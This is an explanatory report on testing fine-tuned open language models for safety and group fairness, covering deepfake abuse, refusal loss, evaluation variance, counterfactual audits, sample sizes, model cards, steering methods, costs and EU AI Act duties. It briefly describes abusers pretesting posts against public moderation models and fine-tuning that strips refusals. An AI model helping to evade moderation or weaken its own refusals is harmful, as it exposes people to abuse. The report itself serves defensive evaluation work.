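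Abusers also adapt to moderation, for example by misspelling words or inventing slang that a classifier trained on last year's posts may miss. A model that reads a written policy has an advantage because a moderator can add a new term to the policy in minutes. But if a platform uses a public model unchanged, abusers can download the same model and check their wording before they post. Retraining the model and keeping the new version private makes this harder. The tests described here used fixed collections of posts, so they don't measure how long any model would stay effective.

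### How do people abuse retrained image models?

NTIA found that open models produce most AI-generated child sexual abuse material and most sexual images of real people made without their consent. Realistic fakes used to take considerable skill and time, but retrained open models, and "nudifying" apps built on them, have made such images cheap and easy to produce in large numbers. Closed models have also been abused this way. One produced the fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift that spread in early 2024. But providers of closed models can block such requests more easily.

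Deepfake pornography is the clearest case of open models reducing equity online. The images mostly target women and teenagers, and NTIA warned that they can drive people out of public life and discredit women who are leaders or journalists. According to a 2023 company report that NTIA cites, women made up 99% of the people targeted. NTIA concluded that open models add to the risk already posed by closed models and older technology, a much firmer finding than it reached on discrimination. It cautioned that such harms are hard to estimate precisely.

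Methods that preserve a model's refusals during retraining offer little protection here, because they depend on a deployer who wants the model to stay safe, and these users want the opposite. Developers have more influence before release, when they choose the training data. NTIA noted that the data for one widely used open image model had included known child abuse material. After release, a website that hosts models can take down an abusive version, but not the copies already downloaded.

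NTIA also warned that the volume of images could overwhelm platforms' safety teams and the police who investigate child abuse. Moderation models can help find sexual images, but an image alone seldom shows whether an adult in it consented or whether it is fake. Platforms therefore also need to give the people pictured a quick way to report it.

An EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026, the European Commission announced that month. An amendment to the EU's AI Act introduced the ban, which also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *The National Law Review* (2026). The ban lets authorities act against companies that offer these apps, but it will be much harder to enforce against someone who runs a retrained model on a home computer.

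## How can a deployer test a retrained model?

A deployer should run the same tests on the developer's original model and the retrained one, because only the comparison shows which faults came from retraining. A single safety score is not enough, since scores change with the random seed, the language of the questions and the person or model grading the answers. Many organisations also have too few records from smaller groups to detect even a large gap in accuracy.

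As Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafeTune*, whoever retrains a model is usually best placed to run these tests, because the damage is in their version, not the one the developer released.

### What should the tests cover?

| Test | What to compare between the two models | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| General safety | Harmful requests answered, in every language that users speak | Lost refusals |
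| Sector safety | Dangerous or unlawful answers in the deployer's field | Wrong doses, or steering home seekers by race |
| Over-refusal | Legitimate requests refused, especially alarming ones from the field | A model that is safe only because it is unhelpful |
| Task accuracy by group | Each kind of error for each group, on records left out of training | An overall improvement that leaves one group behind |
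| Counterfactual cases | Answers that change with a person's group | Unequal treatment of identical cases |
| Monitoring in use | Errors, complaints and staff corrections for each group | Problems with new users, documents or sites |

Testing in this order saves work. Public question sets cover much of general safety and over-refusal, but testing accuracy by group requires carefully labelled records. If a model fails an early test, the deployer can repair it before paying for the labels. Any repair changes the model, so the deployer then restarts the tests.

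*SafeTune* describes a software library that runs the general tests. The library averages a model's refusal rate over seven sets of harmful requests and reports refusals of harmless requests separately. It also tests the model's general ability and knowledge of the field.

The deployer should test the model exactly as it will run in service. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) used a Mistral model with 24 billion weights to predict from census records who was employed. An 8-bit version, which needs less memory, selected 54% of people, compared with 45% for the high-precision version. The 8-bit version also passed a statistical parity check that the high-precision version failed. The check allowed a gap of 5 percentage points between the selection rates for men and women, and the gap was 4.2 points for the 8-bit version and 5.7 for the high-precision one. But when the 8-bit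 version selected the same number of people as the high-precision version, it failed too. Every verdict that changed in this way was within sampling error of the limit, so a deployer should report the gap and its margin of error, not just a pass or fail.

### Why is one safety score not enough?

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues retrained Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca or Dolly. They repeated each run with five random seeds, saved a version after each of five passes through the data, and sent the models 440 harmful requests.

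| What they changed | What happened to the share of harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Random seed | After four passes through Dolly, Llama answered 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests |
| Temperature (how much chance affects each word), from 0 to 0.7 | Llama's average rose slightly, while Mistral's showed no clear change |
| Nothing, with the same test repeated at temperature 0.7 | The result still varied, generally more for retrained models than for the originals |

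Every retrained version did worse than its original, so the loss of safety was real. But a small difference between two retrained models, or between two repair methods, could easily be due to chance. One retrained Llama model criticised a user for asking it to insult Asian students, then on another run called such students "a danger to our nation".

A deployer should retrain the model with several random seeds and ask each resulting version every test question several times, at the temperature users will get. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying on 5.1% of harmful prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1.

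The choice of test questions can reverse the conclusion about whether retraining made a model safer. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) retrained Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics. The retrained model gave fewer harmful answers than the original on one set of harmful requests and more on another.

A deployer can catch errors in automatic scoring by reading a sample of the model's answers. A judge model rated 27.0% of Qwen3-4B's replies to harmful requests as harmful before it was trained to answer multiple-choice science questions, and 48.7% afterward. But models trained this way often replied with a single letter, and the judge marked many of those meaningless replies as unsafe. Scoring programs can also miss refusals, and one did so because of a curly apostrophe.

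Vishnubhotla and colleagues also recommend measuring accuracy on the task alongside safety. On science questions, the safest version of Llama-3.2-1B they made with Safe LoRA gave harmful answers half as often as the ordinary LoRA version, but its accuracy was 46% instead of 55%.

Automated judges can be especially misleading in languages other than English. In *Lost in Refusal* (Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham, 2026), a safety classifier flagged 5.2% of a small model's Korean answers before harmless training and 17.9% after it, with no clear change in English. Korean answers got worse even when the training data contained no Korean. But the classifier exaggerated the change. On one pair of models, it counted a rise of 14.1 points, while three Korean speakers who did not know which model had written each answer found rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points. The classifier also flagged more answers to harmless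 questions after retraining, so it was partly reacting to the model's new style. A clinic could use such a classifier to find possible problems, then ask fluent speakers to judge the answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Testing both models on the same requests also makes smaller changes easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 200 harmful requests, the retrained model newly answers 12 and newly refuses 3. If retraining made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. The probability of a split at least this uneven would be

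$$2\sum_{i=0}^{3}\binom{15}{i}\frac{1}{2^{15}}\approx 0.035$$

This calculation is McNemar's test, which Nikkumbh and colleagues used. If the model gave 10 harmful answers before retraining and 19 after, an ordinary comparison of those totals would give a p-value of about 0.08. That is above the usual cut-off of 0.05, so the deployer would miss the change.

### How does a good counterfactual test work?

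*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen2.5-7B before and after it was retrained to rate how urgently children need emergency care. The researchers took 352 real cases and added one detail at a time, such as the child's race, insurance or need for an interpreter. These additions changed 16.0% of the original model's ratings and 5.3% of the retrained model's.

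The researchers first ran each case five times unchanged. One medical model gave the same rating all five times in only 3.7% of cases, so they excluded it because they could not have separated bias from random variation. They also added symptoms that should change the rating. When they added a seizure, the retrained model rated every child as more urgent, so it was not just ignoring whatever they added. The original model rated 85.8% of the children as more urgent.

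The direction of a change also matters, because rating a sick child as less urgent is usually the more dangerous error. Saying that a child had arrived during a busy night or weekend made the retrained model lower the urgency in 10.5% of cases, compared with 6.5% for a weekday arrival.

A deployer copying this test should compare the versions for different groups with each other. Aljohani and colleagues compared each version with one that had no added detail, so some changes may reflect the extra text rather than the group. For example, adding "speaks English" changed 6.3% of the retrained model's ratings and adding "needs an interpreter" changed 5.4%, which is no sign of bias against families who need interpreters.

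The retrained model was also stable on 245 cases from outside the hospital, but its training data included 245 cases in the same handbook style, so the two sets may overlap. No counterfactual test can detect bias in the notes themselves. If staff write less about some children's pain, every version of those children's cases has the same omission.

### How many people does a comparison between groups need?

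A common rule for the number of people needed in each group is

$$n\approx\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

where $p$ is the average accuracy of the two groups and $\delta$ is the gap that the deployer wants to detect. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*, offered the general rule as a crude estimate, and the *Binary outcome sample size calculator* gives this version for proportions. The 16 is a rounded value of $2(1.96+0.84)^2\approx15.7$. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap.

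To detect a 5-point gap around 80% accuracy, a deployer needs

$$\frac{16\times0.8\times0.2}{0.05^2}=1{,}024$$

people in each group. Even then, it would miss one in five real gaps of this size. A 10-point gap takes only 256 people per group, and a 2.5-point gap takes 4,096.

Testing for equality of opportunity takes more records because it counts only people who actually qualify for the outcome. If one in five applicants needs supportive housing, a deployer has to test about 5,120 applicants from each group to find 1,024 who need it.

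Few datasets are this large. In *KAISEN* (2026), a fairness audit of clinical risk models, the test data covered 78 patient groups with a median of 308 patients each. The smallest, uninsured Black patients, had 30. Rearranging the rule gives the smallest gap that a test can reliably detect:

$$\delta\approx4\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The smallest accuracy gap between two groups that a test can reliably detect depends on how many people are in each group. For a model with 80% accuracy, it is 9 points with 308 people in each group and 29 points with 30. The homelessness study had about 14 women in its test set, so it could have reliably detected a gap in overall accuracy only if the gap was nearly 40 points or more.

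### What if a group is small or nobody recorded who belongs to it?

A test that finds no significant gap for a small group does not show that the model is fair. In simulations for *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a 15-point gap about 95% of the time when the group had 120 members, but only 9% of the time when it had 5. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) explains that some groups are too small for any result to be conclusive. For example, a model that refuses half of all applicants will refuse all three members of a group by chance one time in eight.

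When a group has too few records for a conclusive test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating it as unresolved and reporting its size, the measured gap, the margin of error and the smallest gap the test could detect. The deployer can then collect more records from that group or combine it with similar groups, though this may hide a problem that affects only one of them. The deployer can also examine how the model reaches its decisions. If a housing model relies on postcodes that closely follow race, the deployer has a reason to change it before enough people have been harmed to produce a statistically significant result.

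Counterfactual tests are useful when nobody has recorded group membership, because the tester writes the group into the case. To measure accuracy by group, the deployer could ask a sample of people to volunteer their group and keep the answers out of the model's inputs. The deployer could also guess groups from names or languages, but wrong guesses usually make gaps look smaller. Suppose a model is 85% accurate for one group and 75% for another of equal size, and the guesses put 20% of each group in the other. The measured accuracies would be 83% and 77%, so a 10-point gap would look like 6 points.

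*Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* (2026) audited video moderation by grouping videos by detected language. Harmless videos with no clearly detected language were wrongly flagged at a rate 8 percentage points higher than harmless English ones. But only 12 harmless videos had no clearly detected language, so the comparison had about an 11% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The category also did not correspond to any real community, so even a larger test would not have shown whom the errors affected.

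### Does fairness at one site carry over to another?

A model that is fair in one hospital may be unfair in the next, because a change in patients, equipment or record-keeping can reduce accuracy more for one group than another. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed this in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models to read chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on X-rays from elsewhere, including Spain and Vietnam. Models that were more accurate in Boston tended to be more accurate elsewhere, but models that were fairer in Boston were not reliably fairer elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic, models with smaller gaps between groups in Boston tended to have larger gaps elsewhere.

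In one example, a model trained on images from Stanford wrongly classified sick patients as healthy at almost the same rate for women and men. On the Boston images, this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, leaving a gap of 3.2 points. Correcting the gap at Stanford could not have prevented this, because it was already close to zero.

There is less evidence of this kind for retrained language models. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) found that the fairness of several models, including a retrained 1-billion-weight Llama, differed between two collections of clinical records. The models retrained on American notes also lost accuracy in Pakistan, although the study of those models did not compare groups of patients. Together with the X-ray results, these findings are enough reason to repeat the group tests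 at every new site.

A model with a good overall score at the new site can still do badly for some patients. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) separated patients who resembled a model's training data from those who did not, and found that the model did markedly worse for the second group. That group was a substantial share of patients at some hospitals and a small share at others. A hospital with few such patients could send their cases to a doctor instead of the model.

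Organisations that have AI agents build their models should explicitly ask the agents to check results by demographic group. In *Auto-MD-bench* (2026), AI research agents checked results by age or sex in only 6 of 168 valid experiments on medical tasks.

Monitoring can also provide the records that were missing before launch. If a clinic sees 50 patients a week from a smaller group and someone checks the model's answers for all of them, it will have over 1,000 records after 21 weeks. The clinic should decide in advance how large a gap would make it stop using the model. It should also repeat the safety and counterfactual tests whenever it changes the weights, the instructions or the documents the model can retrieve.

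### Who would document and check the tests?

Deployers usually look for a published model's test results in its model card, a page that describes the model. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Nearly all had a card, and 75% included some safety information. Only 183 used any word related to bias, and that does not prove that anyone tested for bias. More popular models were not better documented.

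A developer's safety results apply only to the version it tested, so Chae and colleagues propose a safety card that anyone who retrains a model must update or replace. The card would list the models that supplied weights or training data, describe the safety training, and report how the new version responds to misuse. After a significant change to the model, whoever made it would have to repeat the safety evaluation.

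The retrainer should fill in the card, since nobody else knows the new data or has the new model. But a retrainer such as a housing charity may not know how the original developer trained the model for safety, and would have to refer to the developer's card. Retrainers also have a reason to report only favourable results. Chae and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest outside audits and checks by the hosting site, but their proposal does not make anyone responsible for carrying them out.

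Hugging Face could check that a model card is complete, but checking that it is true requires running the model. Refusals would be easy to test. If a card claims that a model answers 5% of harmful requests and the real rate is 15%, an auditor who sends 100 random harmful requests has well under a 1% chance of seeing five or fewer answered. Checking accuracy by group is much harder, because the auditor needs labelled records that a hospital or school may be unable to share. A model that a hospital retrains for itself may also never be uploaded to Hugging Face, so the site's checks would not cover it.

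The card would also need stricter requirements to be useful for equity. Measured results are optional, and the minimum recommended check after retraining is a spot check, which is unreliable because results vary between seeds. In the bias section, retrainers state whether they tested for bias, but not how many people from each group took part, so a retrainer could truthfully tick that box after testing a model on 14 women. If the card required group sizes, margins of error and the original model's results, readers could tell a fair result from a test too small to find a problem.

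## When do prompts, filters or a different model work better than retraining?

A deployer should usually try clear instructions and a stronger model before retraining, because neither requires training data. Retraining works better when records must stay on site, when the work depends on local language or practice, when there are a great many similar cases, or when the model must stay the same for years. The training run can now cost less than $20, but expert labels, testing and upkeep cost far more, and small organisations will find them hardest to pay for.

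| Option | What it needs | What it fixes best | What it leaves | When the base model changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | Someone to write and test them | Rules the model can already follow but sometimes ignores | Missing knowledge and some unsafe choices | The text carries over, but its effect may change |
| Filter on input and output | A second model, and staff to handle blocked messages | Recognisable violations | Wrong decisions that look acceptable | The filter carries over |
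| Steering while the model runs | Open weights, a second model and about 100 sample requests | Weakened refusals | Errors in the task itself | Set-up starts again |
| Stronger closed model | Permission to send data outside, and continuing fees | Difficult general tasks | Unfamiliar local practice | The provider sets the date |
| Retraining an open model | Labelled records, hardware and skill | One well-defined local task | Errors in the records, and often weaker refusals | Training starts again, with the same labels |

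### How much can a prompt fix?

A short reminder in the prompt can prevent many unsafe choices. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a study of how models respond to unsafe clinical instructions. Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, led the study, which appeared in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026. The researchers gave 20 open-weight models 601 cases, each with a choice between safe and potentially harmful actions. Some prompts added a reminder to check a request, or refer it to someone else, if it conflicted with safety. With the reminder, harmful choices fell from 16.6% to 10.1%, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

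The reminders therefore prevented about two in five harmful choices, but one answer in ten was still harmful. The models produced over 10 million answers, but these covered only about 150 distinct situations, because 501 of the cases were variants of 50 templates. When the researchers ran the same case in sets of ten, the answers all fell into the same category in only 80.4% of sets. The study tested prepared multiple-choice cases and did not estimate the risk to patients in a working hospital.

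The experiment tested obedience, and a reminder cannot supply a drug dose that the model never learned. But prompts can help models reject false information. An earlier Mount Sinai study tested whether six models would accept invented diseases, test results and symptoms. Medical Economics (2025) reported that they did so in up to 83% of cases without safeguards, and that cautionary prompts reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

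When a prompt leaves too many errors, retraining can reduce them further. In the PolicyAlign experiments, training on a written policy cut the attack success rate much more than putting the same policy in the prompt.

Prompts are less dependable against bias. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes a review in which 22 of 24 studies of medical models found bias. Most of the remedies were prompts, and their results varied. A specialised model may also respond less to instructions, as the finance model did in the mortgage audit.

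### What can filters and steering fix?

A filter on questions and answers works with both open and closed models. But it usually blocks a bad answer without providing a better one, and it cannot detect that an essay grade is too low unless it can grade the essay itself. A good filter may also need retraining, as Zillow's did, although moderation models that take a written policy as input reduce that work.

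A company that hosts a filter for others can also withdraw it. In April 2025, OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before removing an older moderation filter, according to *Deprecations*, its list of product retirements. A school using that filter would have had to test the replacement and choose new cut-off scores, even if its chatbot had not changed.

Steering adjusts the numbers a model computes while it writes an answer, without changing its weights. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) presents CREST, a steering method for specialised models that have lost some of their safety training. CREST takes a safety direction from a general chat model, which can come from a different developer.

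First, the specialised model writes up to 15 tokens. CREST compares its internal numbers with those from earlier safe and unsafe answers to calculate a threat score. If the score is low, the model continues normally. Otherwise, CREST runs the general model twice, once on the request with a safety instruction and once on the partial answer. The difference between its internal numbers in those two runs gives a direction $d$. For the next 50 tokens, CREST changes the specialised model's internal numbers $h$ to

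$$h' = h + \alpha\,\rho\,W d$$

where $W$ converts the direction into the specialised model's own numbers, $\rho$ is the typical size of $h$, and $\alpha$ grows with the threat score. The specialised model then finishes the answer unaided. To set up the method, a deployer needs 50 safe and 50 unsafe prompts from its field.

On 351 programming requests, CREST reduced the share of answers with insecure code from 18% to 14%, or by about 14 answers. An ordinary comparison of the totals gives a p-value of about 0.15, so the improvement could be due to chance. A mathematics model's safety score rose from 92% to 96%. A medical model refused 99% of unsafe requests both before and after steering. However, Gan and colleagues had set its maximum steering strength at 0.02, compared with 1.2 for the other two models, so this result shows only that very weak steering did no harm.

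CREST hardly changed accuracy on ordinary tasks, but answers took 1.3 times as long. With one general model as the guide, an older approach that mixes in the guide's word choices cut the mathematics model's accuracy from 79.0% to 27.7%. This was mostly because the model kept writing after reaching the right answer and ended on a wrong one. Gan and colleagues did not compare groups of people, so their results don't show whether steering makes a model fairer.

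### Is a stronger model the better choice?

For difficult medical questions, the choice of model can matter more than a safety reminder. *Millions Ask Chatbots About Their Health. Too Many Answers Could Hurt Them* (Klaus and MacCarthy, 2026) reports results from NOHARM, a test of 100 clinical cases developed with 29 doctors. The best model, GPT-5.5, gave advice that could cause severe harm 8.9% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the worst, Meta's open Llama 4 Maverick. Llama 4 is about a year older, so the gap does not show that open models are inherently less safe. Even 8.9% is too high for a chatbot to work unsupervised, and *Study Finds AI Still Falls Short on Safety* (UVA Research News, 2026) also reports that advanced models need human oversight in patient care.

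Hospitals that cannot send records outside often have to use much smaller models. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital* (Xu, Pythoud and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models with 8 to 24 billion weights on French records at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland. Simple searches went well. The researchers hid two sentences in long discharge letters, one naming a dinosaur and the other giving its colour, and Llama 3.1 almost always worked out the colour.

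The models did badly on harder tasks. The best F1 score for finding immune-related side effects in cancer patients' notes was 0.35. Three clinicians reviewed diagnoses and treatment plans for ten neurology cases, and no model earned a "satisfied" rating on any criterion. When the models rewrote discharge letters for patients, the new versions were no easier to read according to a readability measure, and some were harder.

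These were older models, and Xu and colleagues did not test a larger one on the same records, so their study doesn't show how much a larger model would have helped. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for MIMIC-IV Clinical Note Summarization* compared 16 models on American hospital notes and found that small ones often summarised them about as well as larger ones, at lower cost. A hospital should therefore test small models on its own task before ruling them out.

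Choosing a medical version of a model did not prevent invented information. Meditron3-Phi4 invented information in 11 of 20 translations, compared with 2 of 20 for Phi4, the general model it was built from. Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to Meditron3-Phi4's medical training, which cut outputs off at 1,000 tokens. Another Meditron model gave "John Doe" as the patient's name in every record.

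### Can a deployer still retrain a closed model?

Some providers retrain closed models on a customer's data. The customer gets a strong base model without buying hardware, but must still send its records to the provider, and the retraining can weaken the model's refusals just as it does in open models.

Fine-tuning a vendor's hosted model is becoming a less dependable option. In May 2026, OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its self-service fine-tuning, and existing customers cannot start new training after 6 January 2027. Their retrained models will run only until OpenAI retires the base models. OpenAI has scheduled the shutdown of retrained versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 for 23 October 2026. Customers who lose a model this way keep their data but have to start again with another one.

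According to *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI told developers that newer models follow instructions better and that prompts are now cheaper and faster. Google and Amazon still offered fine-tuning of closed models in May. Microsoft plans to keep retrained versions of GPT-4.1 running until October 2027, a year after it retires the ordinary version. It has also opened one form of GPT-5 fine-tuning, with restricted access.

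### Where does retraining have the advantage?

The Lausanne study also contains a strong case for retraining. The hospital had retrained a small French language model on 3,010 of its own documents to find details that could identify patients. The table compares the retrained model's F1 scores with the best score from any of the six chat models.

| Detail | Best chat model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
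| Names | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Dates | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Telephone numbers | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Addresses | 0.08 | 0.79 |

The published overall scores are 0.34 for the best chat model and 0.94 for the retrained one, but they seem to use different kinds of average. A plain average over the seven reported categories gives about 0.39 and 0.90. Examples in the prompts might also have helped the chat models, which were given none. Even so, a gap this large is good evidence for retraining when the task is narrow and the records are private. Data protection rules similarly restrict German hospitals to locally run models for documenting tumours.

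Retraining can also match a closed model on work in a local language. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026) retrained Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion weights, to find symptoms and vaccinations in Japanese clinic notes. They trained it on 500 notes using one graphics card. Its F1 score was 0.906, compared with 0.875 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model from 2024 that was given examples in its prompt. The difference could be due to chance, but the retrained model can run inside a closed network. A current closed model might do better than either.

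The same experiment shows why retraining suits high volumes. Claude's prompt contained 18 worked examples, while the retrained model's contained one. If each example took 300 tokens, the longer prompt would add 5,100 tokens to every note, or 5.1 billion over a million notes. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but a small retrained model needs far less of it.

A deployer with its own copy of an open model decides when to replace it. Microsoft plans to retire GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 about a year after their release, so a clinic using them would have to repeat its tests every year. An open model on someone else's servers can also be retired, and Microsoft has set a retirement date for Llama 3.1 on its service. However, a deployer that keeps an old model will miss improvements that other organisations get.

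### Who can afford to retrain?

The training run costs little compared with the rest of the work of retraining a model. *Tinker Model Pricing* (Huynh, 2026) lists a price of $0.44 per million training tokens for Qwen3-8B on Tinker, a service from Thinking Machines. At that price, a LoRA run with three passes through 10,000 records of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $13. Huynh estimates that renting computing power directly could cost between a quarter and half as much for a small model. Both options send the records to another company, so a clinic that cannot share its records needs its own hardware.

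Labelling costs much more than training. Suppose a clinic wants to compare accuracy across four groups of patients and needs 1,024 labelled records from each. At three minutes per record and $100 an hour for a clinician's time, labelling would cost about $20,500, over 1,500 times as much as the training run. The clinic needs those test labels even if it only changes the prompt. Retraining adds the cost of labelling training data, checking that the model still refuses the requests it should, and maintaining the model.

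Labelling fewer notes can leave some patients out. Yoshihara and colleagues could label only 802 of their 2,020 notes. Patients with unlabelled notes had a median age of 3, compared with 15 for those with labelled notes, so the youngest children had less influence on both training and testing.

Hardware is an obstacle even for some large hospitals. The Lausanne hospital's three graphics cards had 72 gigabytes of memory in total but were too old for the format some models used. Converting those models to an older format doubled the memory they needed, so one with 24 billion weights would have taken about 96 gigabytes. Xu and colleagues left the chat models as they were because many healthcare institutions lack the computing power to retrain them. A safety-net clinic, which treats people who cannot pay, is unlikely to be better equipped.

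Small organisations could gain from better general models, because a school or housing charity can write a prompt without hiring an engineer. They are most likely to fall behind when the people they serve differ from the people big developers had in mind. For example, a clinic whose patients speak a language that is scarce in training data has more reason to retrain a model than a wealthy hospital does, but it has less money to do so.

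If twelve clinics each had 90 suitable patients from a small patient group, they would have 1,080 by working together, enough to detect a 5-point gap in accuracy that none of them could detect alone. They could also split the cost of labels and share one LoRA update, as long as they first checked that it didn't leak patients' details. Each clinic would still need to test the model on its own patients.

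## Who is legally responsible for a retrained model?

In both the EU and the US, most legal duties fall on whoever sells or uses a system for sensitive decisions. That is often the organisation that retrained the model, such as a hospital that builds a tool for its own wards. A company that retrains a model and only publishes the weights has much lighter duties. The EU's main rules for sensitive uses will not apply until December 2027, and US duties vary by sector.

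Suppose a developer publishes an open model, a small company retrains it on marked essays and publishes the new weights, and a school uses the retrained model to grade coursework. The developer, the company and the school each have a different legal position.

### What do the developer and the retrainer owe in the EU?

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks, and for AI systems, which are products built around models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it for the authorities and for companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

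Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from both kinds of documentation unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. The small company needs information about its base model's training data to trace a bias to its source, but it may therefore learn less about that data than a customer of a closed developer would.

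The Act recognises that fine-tuning can create a new model but does not specify when. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) took the view that a retrainer becomes the provider of a general-purpose model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it compares the computing used for retraining with the computing used for the original training:

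$$\frac{C_{\text{retraining}}}{C_{\text{original}}}>\frac{1}{3}$$

The computing used to train a given model is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed. If the developer trained the model on 15 trillion tokens, the company would have to retrain it on about 5 trillion to pass the threshold. Three passes through 10,000 essays of 1,000 tokens each come to 30 million tokens, so the company would have to process nearly 170,000 times as many.

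A retrainer that cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a fixed threshold of a third of $10^{23}$ operations for most models, or a third of $10^{25}$ for those with systemic risk. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, retraining a model of 8 billion weights on those essays takes about $1.4\times10^{18}$ operations, some 23,000 times below the lower threshold. The Commission accepts that few retrainers reach the threshold today and expects more to as retraining runs grow. Retrainers that reach it generally have to document only their own changes and data, but if the original model has systemic risk, they take on the full duties for such models.

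This test is a poor guide to safety because it measures how much computing a retrainer used, not how the retraining changed the model. Guo and colleagues found that retraining on 100 harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. The guidelines are not binding and the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat a small run as a significant change. But it states in its FAQ that retrainers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

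### When does a retrainer become responsible for a high-risk system?

The stricter duties depend on what a system is for. The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, check the training data for bias, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and show that it meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system and monitor how it performs.

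A school that builds its own exam grader from an open model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, however little retraining it did. If a company sells the school a finished grader, the company is the provider and the school is only the deployer. The legal position is less clear if the company publishes only weights, because weights alone are not a finished system.

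Responsibility can also move after a system is on the market. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, its online text of that part of the Act, an organisation becomes the provider if it does any of these things:

- puts its own name on a high-risk system;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk.

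A school that uses a general chatbot to grade exams could fall under the last of these without retraining anything. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) similarly advises that a user who applies a general-purpose system to a high-risk purpose may take on the provider's duties.

However, the vendor may already be responsible. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its vendor presents as suitable for almost anything counts as high-risk unless the vendor consistently excludes high-risk uses. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes those uses. If the chatbot was already high-risk, the school would remain a deployer unless it substantially modified the chatbot.

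It is unclear when retraining counts as a substantial modification. Under the Act, this depends on whether the provider planned for the change in its original assessment, and whether the change affects compliance or the system's purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, noted in June that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this. A vendor that expects schools to retrain its grader could reduce the uncertainty by describing and testing such retraining in its original assessment.

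When responsibility moves to a new provider, the original provider must give it technical documentation, tell it about known limitations and failures, and let it test the system. These duties don't apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. Vendors therefore have a good reason to add such a statement, and a school that became the new provider would then lack the information it needs to meet its own duties.

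### Which of the five sectors are high-risk?

Four of the five sectors have at least some high-risk uses. The table uses examples from the European Commission's *Essential Services* and its companion pages, *Education and vocational training*, *Law Enforcement* and *Administration of justice and democratic processes*. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that medical devices come under separate product rules.

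| Sector | High-risk uses | Uses outside the high-risk rules |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Medical devices that need an outside assessment, eligibility for public care, emergency triage | Summarising medical reports for an official who must review them before deciding on benefits |
| Education | Marks that count towards a final grade, admissions, placement, exam monitoring | A language app that students choose to use for practice |
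| Criminal justice | Predicting reoffending for police, probation officers, prisons or courts; drafting judgments | Predicting where burglaries will happen without identifying anyone |
| Housing | Allocating social housing, credit scores used for tenancies or mortgages | Valuing a property as security for a loan |
| Online platforms | Content moderation is not on the list | Finding posts that break a platform's rules |

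Apart from regulated products, only listed uses count as high-risk, so a leasing chatbot that doesn't assess anyone's credit or eligibility would probably not be covered. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires platforms to give users reasons for removing their posts and a way to complain.

A system on the EU AI Act's high-risk list is not exempt just because a person checks its output. It can be exempt if it only prepares material for a human decision and does not profile people. Under the draft guidelines, a specific recommendation about a person goes beyond preparation, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

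A tool that only summarised casenotes for a housing official might be exempt. In the homelessness study, however, the summaries went into a model that predicted placements. The European Commission would assess linked parts like these as one system, so a city that used the predictions to allocate social housing could not exempt the summariser by calling it a separate program.

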